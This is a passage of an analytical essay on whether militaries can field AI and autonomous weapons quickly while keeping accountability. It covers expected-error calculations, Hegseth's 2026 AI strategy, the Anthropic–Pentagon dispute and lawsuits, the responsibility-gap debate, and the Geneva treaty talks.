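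If *p* is the chance that the machine is bad, fielding at once gives 36 + 108*p* expected errors and testing first gives 42 + 18*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 6/90, or about 7 per cent. The break-even is low because testing first adds only six errors if the machine is good and prevents 84 if it is bad.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends mainly on assuming that the test is always accurate and that the delay does no other military harm. Relaxing the first assumption does not change the result much. If the test passes one in three bad machines, testing first still gives about 54 expected errors at the 30 per cent risk, well below 68, and the break-even rises only to about 9 per cent.

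The harm caused by delay can reverse the answer. At the 30 per cent risk, fielding at once is the better choice only if three months without the machine would do as much harm as 21 errors. That might be true on a base that drones attack every night, but it would be much harder to show for software that ranks buildings as targets. The calculation also counts all errors equally, whether the machine fires at a decoy or a bus.

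The last row of the table drops another assumption, that a force keeps a bad machine for the whole year. If commanders notice the errors and withdraw the machine after one month, fielding at once does slightly better than testing first, even at the 30 per cent risk. If they need two months, the two plans come out equal. This is the best case for learning by use, and it requires someone to find out what each engagement hit and whether the machine was at fault. The crew of a counter-drone gun can inspect the wreckage. After a strike on a truck behind enemy lines, the force may not learn for months who was inside, if it ever does. A force that fields early therefore needs to investigate its strikes more closely than one that tests first. Even if it withdraws a bad machine after a month, the machine's mistakes will already have harmed people.

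### The strategy of January 2026

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January contains no such calculation. In the memorandum, Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his staff that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but AI developers use the word for how reliably a model does what people intend. On that reading, he considered slowness a greater risk than unreliable behaviour. In the example, he would be right if the chance of a bad machine were below about 7 per cent, or if delay did enough harm of other kinds, but he estimated neither.

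Hegseth's ranking also covers very different uses of AI. One of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It makes sense to field a model early and correct it later if its mistakes do little damage, such as misreading an expense claim, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

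Hegseth ordered arrangements with suppliers to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. That deadline is too short for a three-month test. Frequent updates also make test results go out of date sooner, since the next model may behave differently. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The two rounds of senior review for autonomous weapons come from a departmental directive, so the board could apparently waive them too.

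In a speech a few days later, Hegseth said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This view has some merit, because a commander can lose soldiers when a certificate comes late, and the office that issued it seldom takes the blame. But a faulty weapon is also an operational risk, and the department measures that risk by testing.

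In the strategy, Hegseth wanted "single accountable leaders" for the projects and monthly reports on how fast they deploy. These leaders are accountable for delivery, not for what a weapon hits. He also ordered officials to measure usage and "mission impact", which could include errors if officials chose to count them.

Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, so that no supplier's usage policy would limit lawful military applications. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to contractors, predicts that the choice of supplier will depend more on how quickly a company updates its models and whether it will support unconstrained lawful use. It also predicts tension with the safety limits that AI companies build into their commercial products.

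### Counter-drone weapons and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The case for haste is most persuasive for weapons that shoot down or jam drones, since a base without them may have no other good defense. In a directive dated 28 September 2026 and released on 2 October, Hegseth told reviewers to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the bottlenecks Hegseth had in mind include permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews, and the "authority to operate" that a system needs before it may run on military networks.

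Some of the changes save time with little loss of scrutiny. A joint task force, JIATF-401, will keep hazard assessments, technical data and approved safety measures in one place, so a second base does not have to repeat the first one's work. A single approval process should cut the wait for an authority to operate from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems", so testing is still required.

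The new reporting rules are more worrying. Vincent reports that the corrected version of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The same task force leads the effort to field counter-drone weapons. If reviewers must report every refusal to it but not every approval that goes wrong, they have a reason to approve doubtful cases. The directive covers sites inside the United States, where a badly tested jammer could disrupt radios at a nearby airport.

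The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would extend the emphasis on fast fielding to drones and robots in general. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a four-star command with "service-like authorities", so it would have its own budget, purchasing powers and career paths, somewhat like the Army or the Navy. A planning team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it and wants to move spending decisions closer to frontline units. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, intend to judge success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a fielded solution that can be scaled up. They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

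*Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that by Hegseth's own admission the command's purpose is "to cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". His criticism is a little unfair, because a closely observed battlefield trial is still a test, and in the example it can do better than waiting. But the Pentagon has published few details about the command, and it is not yet clear who would record errors or who could order a failing weapon out of service.

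Congress could ask those questions before it passes the legislation the new command requires. Project Agincourt calls for consulting Congress about the command's purchasing powers by 31 December 2026 and sending the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the planning memorandum that Vincent obtained. Hegseth could then set up part of the command without a vote.

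### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon already limited the military's use of Claude when Hegseth issued his strategy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

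Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael and later in public. He wrote in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI systems were too unreliable to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted. To his knowledge, the two restrictions had not held up the military's use of Claude. On surveillance, Anthropic did not consider a promise to stay within the law enough. Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, since the government can buy detailed records of people's movements without a warrant and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

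The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use. According to the German broadcaster DW, its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier deciding the matter. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, later wrote in a post quoted by the news site MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, said that those "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war.

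This is also a serious argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company whose model the army depends on. But the argument depends on officials answering for how they use such weapons and on the law setting real limits on them. The Pentagon's own directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

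It is also unclear how much of a veto Anthropic had. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them by technical means and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Michael was more worried about what the company might do later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which he cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

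At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that Hegseth's first threat implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

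The Pentagon gave up a system it had already fielded so that no supplier could restrict a future one. The military was using Claude on classified networks, and Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting. The decision may be reasonable if other companies' models are as good, but it means the department itself put freedom from supplier restrictions ahead of speed.

Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results partly conflict. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the procurement statute that Hegseth relied on. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon remains free to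 choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority considered it irrelevant whether Anthropic's motives were good, and concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Henderson argued in dissent that the law was never meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being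 designated a threat.

At the hearing in May, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both judges suggested that this unpredictability helped to justify the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If the judges are right about the technology, the same is true of models from suppliers that accept the clause, which is a reason to test all of them for longer.

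The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court may well agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

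## The case that accountability delayed is accountability denied

A government that fields a weapon first and checks it later asks people to trust that someone will still answer for its mistakes. The objection that accountability delayed is accountability denied adapts the old legal maxim "justice delayed is justice denied", which means that a remedy can come too late to be worth anything.

The idea that justice delayed is justice denied goes back at least to Magna Carta in 1215, which promised neither to deny nor to delay justice (O'Toole 2010, *Quote*). The British politician William Gladstone used the modern wording on 16 March 1868, in a speech on Ireland that Yale Alumni Magazine's *You can quote them* reprints. A reader of the magazine then found an earlier version in an American schoolbook of 1815, where George Dillwyn wrote that delayed justice is "little better than justice denied".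 Dillwyn's milder wording suits accountability for weapons better, because a late inquiry into a strike is usually worth something.

The maxim can express two complaints about autonomous weapons. One is that the inquiry into a strike comes so late that nobody can establish what happened or hold anyone accountable. The other is that governments put off binding limits until their armed forces depend on the weapons and will not give them up. Better records might resolve the first complaint but not the second.

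### When the inquiry comes too late

The complaint about inquiries rests on four claims:

1. Accountability works partly in advance, because people who expect to answer for a strike hesitate before ordering it.
2. At machine speed nobody has time to hesitate over each strike, so any reckoning has to come afterwards.
3. By then the software has changed, logs have disappeared, staff have moved on and secrecy rules cover what remains.
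4. Nobody therefore answers for the strike, and people who foresee this stop hesitating.

Accountability helps civilians most by making soldiers hesitate before they act, since no court can bring back the dead. Delayed accountability can still have this effect. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that prompt punishment deters better than late punishment. Criminologists have since found good evidence that the likelihood of punishment deters people, but much weaker evidence that its promptness does. If soldiers respond the same way, an inquiry that is late but certain should still make them careful. Delay does harm mainly by making a finding less likely. Suppose that each year one in three of the remaining inquiries loses an essential record or witness. After one year, 67 per cent of inquiries could still reach a finding, after three years 30 per cent, and after five years 13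 per cent.

Stop Killer Robots' *Mind the Gap* describes the obstacles to bringing criminal or civil cases over fully autonomous weapons, and warns that even a successful case might neither deter future harm nor satisfy the victims. An operator cannot take care to prevent an act by the weapon that she could not foresee, but she can hesitate before switching it on. That hesitation may be enough for a ship's gun that will fire only at missiles for the next hour. It offers much less protection when a commander releases a weapon over a road for a week.

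Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new AI models makes the loss of evidence a real danger. If a supplier released a new model every month, an inquiry that opened two years after a strike would find software some 24 versions newer than the one that chose the target. The officer who approved the strike may have changed posts, and the contractor may have reassigned the engineers. Armed forces can prevent much of this loss by storing every version of a program, preserving the relevant logs when someone reports civilian deaths, and taking statements before staff leave. Late inquiries fail for lack of evidence mostly where these steps are not compulsory.

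### The responsibility gap

In the view of Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, even a prompt inquiry with complete records would not solve the problem. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify the killing.

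The designers are one candidate for blame, and they deserve it if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong people, the buyer accepted that risk. And the more autonomous the system is, the less the designers' decisions determine what it does. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who sent the aircraft might also be held responsible. Armies already expect officers to answer for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that they could treat an autonomous weapon the same way. He thinks this becomes unfair once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine whom it attacks.

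The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and nobody knows how to make a computer suffer in a way that victims would recognise as punishment. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their officers do not control everything they do, but are too young to bear full blame.

Sparrow's conclusion also depends on the premise that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks an army owes this respect even to its enemies. He argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes, and concludes that using one would be unethical. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Sparrow (2010) said he wrote the paper partly because he feared that military robots might "blur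 the responsibility for killing" until nobody could answer for particular deaths. The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

Some philosophers accept that someone must answer for what autonomous weapons do, and look for a person who could. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This would reduce delay, because the responsible person would be known before any strike, and it would give that person a strong reason to hesitate. Fairness is a harder problem, because a general who signs for 10,000 strikes will answer for some that no amount of care could have prevented. She will also have a motive not to look for errors. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS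 in War*, similarly wants a formal mechanism that would impute accountability to people.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow relies on an incoherent idea, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. In its view, if the weapon really decides, it should answer for its decisions, and if it does not, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. But young children make real decisions without being held criminally responsible for them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers punishing the machine itself, which Sparrow thought hopeless. Even if that made sense for some future robot, it would give commanders and companies little reason to be careful with present ones.

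Perhaps the best reply is that people can answer for the risks they take, even when they did not choose the result. Suppose a commander releases a weapon beside a crowded market, knowing that it picks the wrong target one time in twenty. She chose to take that risk, even though she did not choose which family the weapon would kill. On this view, a gap in accountability remains only when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still attacked the wrong people. Artillery causes such deaths too, and the state can still answer for them. It is harder to say whether a criminal court would convict someone for taking a risk like the commander's.

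Sparrow's later comments suggest that the gap is narrow for weapons now in use. In 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a Russian drone with AI guidance had killed three Ukrainian civilians at a petrol station. The drone's makers had designed it to recognise propane tanks and crash into them. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow said it was unclear to him that the drone was fully autonomous, since a person had decided to attack gas cylinders, chosen the station and launched the weapon. That person could answer for the deaths if anyone could identify him and bring him before a court, but these are practical obstacles that delay makes worse.

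Sparrow no longer rests his whole case on the gap he described in 2007. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) conceded that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics had allowed, though he still found something wrong with such targeting. The gap would matter most for a weapon free to choose among many kinds of target, including people.

### Errors made years before the strike

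If the commander could not foresee a mistake, whoever trained the system may have caused it. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* attributes the phrase "temporal accountability collapse" to Laurie Blank, a law professor at Emory University. The phrase refers to classification errors that enter a model during training, years before a strike. By the time someone dies, it is hard to connect the death to the original human mistake.

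In American campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen after 2001, "signature strikes" targeted people for how they behaved and sometimes, according to Responsible Statecraft, for being men of military age in a particular town. If engineers train a model on records that label those men as fighters, the model may flag similar men in another country ten years later. The article says this mislabeling is already built into targeting AI but names no system trained on those records. The danger is still plausible, because a model reproduces the labels it learns from.

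The attribution to Blank is second-hand. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) makes a fuller argument along these lines. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, observes that lawyers have one body of rules for starting a war and another for fighting it, but little for preparing for one. He divides preparation into four kinds: acquiring weapons, placing forces in advance, gathering intelligence, and training people. In each, designers of military software may settle questions of law and policy long before anyone uses it. For example, a programmer who decides that a screen will show a target's probability score but not the number of people nearby influences every later decision an officer makes from that screen.

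Lubin objects that lawyers apply existing rules only after harm has happened. He wants them to examine peacetime preparations too, under *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. For military AI this might mean a new treaty, but he thinks lawyers could more often read existing rules as already covering preparation. Either way, they could trace a violation back to the people who delegated the decision to a machine when they designed it.

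This partly undercuts the idea of a collapse. An engineer who labels images in an office has time to think and leaves emails, test results and a dated record of each change, while a soldier in a trench may leave no record at all. An early mistake can therefore be easier to document than a late one. The harder problem is that hundreds of people may have labelled the images, none of them meaning any harm, so each bears only a small share of the blame. An army could deal with this by naming one official, before the model goes into service, to approve the training data and answer for it.

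### Judging war by technical effectiveness alone

Advocates of autonomy can concede that it makes responsibility harder to assign but argue that fewer people will die. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, makes this case in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which challenges critics who object to such weapons because they are not human. Soldiers misjudge probabilities, cling to first impressions and act in anger, and Heller doubts that training can correct these failings. He objects that arguments from duty or dignity would forbid autonomous weapons even if they led to fewer civilian deaths.

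Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. Schwarz is the political theorist who disputed Keith Dear's case for speed, and Renic is a lecturer in ethics at the University of New South Wales. They traced some of Heller's evidence to companies with products to sell. One figure, 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, came from a technology firm's material. Another, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a device that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Neither test involved smoke, camouflage or an enemy trying to deceive the sensor.

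They also want people to judge a system by what it does in use. For example, they cite reporting that a person using Project Maven, the American targeting programme, could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Comparing "humans" with "machines" leaves out this arrangement, in which people remain formally in charge while the machine sets their pace.

These are good reasons to distrust the figures, but better tests could address them. Schwarz and Renic concede that more data and better hardware will probably fix some of the faults they describe, but they have a deeper objection that would remain. They argue that the law of war assumes the person who kills can understand what killing means and take responsibility for it, and that engineering measures leave this out. Heller says that people still decide what kinds of target a machine will attack, but Schwarz and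 Renic question whether setting criteria in advance is the same as deciding to kill someone. A family whose house the new system hit still do not know why, even if they learn that it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers did.

Accountability also affects how many people die, because investigators find faults that others can correct. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 wrongful strikes in a year, and honest inquiries reduce the number by a fifth each year. Over five years, they would carry out about 336. A machine that carries out 70 a year and never improves, because nobody investigates it, would look much safer in the first year but would carry out 350 over the same five years.

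Heller's side can fairly answer that engineers might correct the machine without blaming anyone. He also argues more broadly that human soldiers leave gaps in accountability too. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes that such gaps are inevitable, whether or not a machine caused the mistake. If armies seldom answer for mistakes now, that is a reason to improve their inquiries before increasing the number of strikes.

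### Lessons from air crashes

Aviation is strong evidence that a late inquiry can still be useful. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders, study the wreckage and publish the cause. Regulators then make airlines correct the fault in every aircraft of that type. Flying has become far safer as a result, although each inquiry comes too late for the people on board.

Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, accident inquiries aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Pilots and mechanics speak more freely when they are not defending themselves. Aviation therefore shows that delay need not prevent learning. It is weaker evidence about accountability, because the safety inquiry itself imposes no consequences and courts deal with liability separately. Air forces often separate safety from liability in the same way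 after their own crashes.

Delay can be deadly even in aviation. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Within weeks, investigators learned that an automatic control system had pushed the nose down, but regulators let the model keep flying. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days. The final report on the first crash appeared in October 2019, seven months after the second crash.

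The harm from a delay depends on how often people use the faulty machine before they correct it. If a fault in targeting software causes one wrongful strike in every 200, a force that carries out 2,000 strikes before correcting the fault would be expected to make about ten wrongful ones.

| Strikes a day | Wrongful strikes before correction, if it takes 30 days | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|
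| 10 | 1 or 2 | about 18 |
| 100 | 15 | about 183 |

A delay in finding a fault does more harm when a force strikes more often, even if investigators work as quickly as before. A force that strikes ten times as often has to find the fault ten times as quickly to do no more harm, so an inquiry that took a year would have to finish in about 36 days. During Operation Epic Fury, U.S. Central Command said it had struck more than a thousand targets in 24 hours. At that pace, a fault that makes one strike in 200 wrongful would cause at least five wrongful strikes in a day, before any inquiry had begun.

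War also lacks most of the conditions that make crash inquiries work. The enemy often holds the ground where the bomb fell. The force that fired usually investigates itself, and it has military reasons to keep its software secret. Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigators with binding rights of access, on the model of ICAO, together with compulsory disclosure of the algorithm after a strike and liability under a treaty for civilian harm. But a state at war is unlikely to show outsiders its targeting software. A more modest version would face less resistance: an inspector within the government but outside the chain of command, with a security clearance and the power to stop the software's use.

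### Logs against memory

Some of the features that make machines hard to blame also make them easier to study. Two years after a night raid, a soldier remembers it badly and has reasons to tell it in his own favour. A computer can save the sensor image, the time, the software version, the score it gave the target and the name of the person who approved the strike. Investigators with a saved copy of the program and its inputs can also rerun the decision, which they cannot do with an officer's judgement. They can remove a parked lorry from the image, or change the time of day, and see whether the program still marks the building as a target.

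In principle, then, a late inquiry into a machine could learn more than a prompt inquiry into a person, but only if someone has saved the right records. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at an American base in Jordan. According to Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, the strikes killed a student, and the military now says it cannot tell whether particular strikes relied on machine-learning algorithms. If that is right, investigators cannot establish whether there is a program to examine. The military may never have linked the software's output to individual strikes, so its statement does not show that logs once existed and disappeared.

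A log can also be complete and still leave out what an inquiry needs. It may show that the program gave a building a score of 0.87 and that a captain pressed "approve" nine seconds later. It will not show what the captain knew, what she thought the score meant or whether she felt free to refuse. Only people can supply that, and their memories fade. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* therefore calls for records of the decisions that operators, commanders and legal advisers make throughout a system's life. It recommends a form that outsiders can review, because records that only the force can read do little for accountability. One written sentence about why the captain approved the strike might help an inquiry more than a gigabyte of sensor data, but she has no time to write it if she spends only nine seconds on each target.

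### Rules that wait for the weapons

The other complaint about delay is that governments are fielding the weapons before they agree on a standard for judging people's conduct, which even a perfect inquiry would need. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, quotes an ICRC warning that while states disagree about what the law requires, some may develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful. Each state that does so would then have a precedent to cite and an investment to protect.

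Campaigners and many governments want the missing standard to be meaningful human control. The phrase has spread since 2013, largely through the work of the British organisation Article 36, but it has no agreed definition. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) includes among its elements that a person must be able to judge whether an attack's effects are legally and morally acceptable, and must bear responsibility for them. How much control is enough depends on the situation. A warship's crew might have enough over a gun that can fire only at incoming missiles, while headquarters staff might lack it over software whose recommendations they have no time to question.

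The demand tries to prevent the responsibility gap by requiring that someone who can be held accountable is involved from the start. The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", leaves officials freer to decide that the judgement took place when someone designed or activated the weapon. That flexibility is useful if one standard has to cover weapons as different as a missile interceptor and an attack drone, but it also makes the standard harder to enforce because fewer actions clearly violate it.

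Human Rights Watch has pressed for a binding treaty, arguing in part that operators may escape criminal liability and that programmers and developers may escape civil liability, which would deny victims their right to a remedy. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that as officers accept probability scores in place of their own judgement, the standard of civilian protection may "drift downwards" without anyone deciding to lower it. This is a good argument against waiting, because the lower standard may already be ordinary practice by the time governments write the rules. The paper asks states to set out in their own doctrine how they will maintain the present level of protection, which they can do without a treaty.

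According to Human Rights Watch (2025), governments including Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala also raised the accountability gap at a United Nations meeting in May 2025. Algeria said that autonomous weapons challenge the right to life by removing human judgement from decisions to kill.

Guyot and Moyes (2026) take the case against waiting furthest. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for Article 36, they call on states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until international rules are in place. This is the opposite of Hegseth's approach. But a halt would most disadvantage the states that observed it, and it would be as hard to verify as a promise to keep human approval.

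Past weapons treaties give some support to both sides. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army relied on them. Anti-personnel landmines had been in use for decades when most of the world's states banned them in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Late rules can still save many lives, as the landmine ban has, but states that already depend on a weapon are harder to persuade. Armies already depend on autonomous air defences, as they did on landmines. Weapons that choose freely among people and vehicles are closer to the lasers because armies rely on them less, but that reliance is growing each year.

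### The decision in Geneva

The convention's members had the chance to start negotiating a treaty at their review conference in November 2026. An expert group had prepared for the conference over three years, in 30 days of formal meetings, and on 4 September it adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a monumental result". The elements include the disputed definition, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The group left open whether the agreement would be binding.

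At a preparatory meeting the following week, delegations already disagreed about what to do next, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the remaining issues. Britain and China were more cautious. Britain asked for a way forward with broad support, and China for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

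Russia told the meeting that its position had not changed. It said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but said that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control, which would let a state describe almost any arrangement as human control. Russia also opposed moving the subject to another forum.

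Jurist reports that at the conference the United States favoured non-binding norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated its view that existing law is enough. It also referred to an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The American position allows for new norms if they are non-binding, while Russia questions whether states need any new restrictions.

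Most governments at the conference took the opposite view, that the drafters of the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, that figure includes states merely open to negotiating such an instrument. The convention has 128 parties, but it works by consensus, so a few of them can block the rest.

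On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the draft is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it delays prohibitions on weapons that target people. Nine days before the decision, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

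The timetable supports those who complain of delay, even though the mandate gives the group something to write and not just permission to keep talking. A protocol to this convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, and the one on blinding lasers took effect almost three years after it was adopted. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would come into force in the second half of 2031, and would bind only the states that accepted it. The planned American command for autonomous warfare is due to reach initial capability in October 2027, while the diplomats are still drafting.

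States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for landmines. Without the consensus rule they might finish earlier, but the United States and Russia, the two military powers that did most to prevent a negotiating mandate in Geneva, probably would not take part. The treaty could still give courts, suppliers and allied armies a standard to apply, though it would not legally bind either country unless it joined.

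## The case that speed and accountability can be combined

Those who think speed and accountability are compatible want to move human judgement from each shot to the decisions people make before an autonomous weapon fires, and to make a named person answer for each of those decisions. Armed forces do not need a treaty to decide who that person will be. Many of these decisions are slow, however fast the weapon fires. Engineers choose what its sensors look for, testers measure how often it errs, lawyers decide where forces may use it, and a commander decides whether to switch it on.

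This differs from the "blank check" of Champagne and Tonkens, under which one senior person would answer for whatever the machines do. Here the tester answers for the test and the commander for activating the weapon. Each also has a reason to hesitate while there is still time to do so. A commander may have an hour to think before activating a gun that will then fire within two seconds.

The idea works only if the early decisions determine what the weapon does and investigators can reconstruct those decisions afterwards. Most of the steps meant to ensure this are already in American rules or in a draft law.

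### From the test range to the incident report

The method begins with tests under conditions like those of war. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires evidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, and test again after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. The results are useful for accountability only if testers also report the conditions. Suppose a gun mistakes two in 100 harmless aircraft for drones on a clear night and nine in 100 in heavy rain. Investigators can fairly blame a commander who read those figures and used the gun in a storm, but they can hardly blame one who read only that it had passed.

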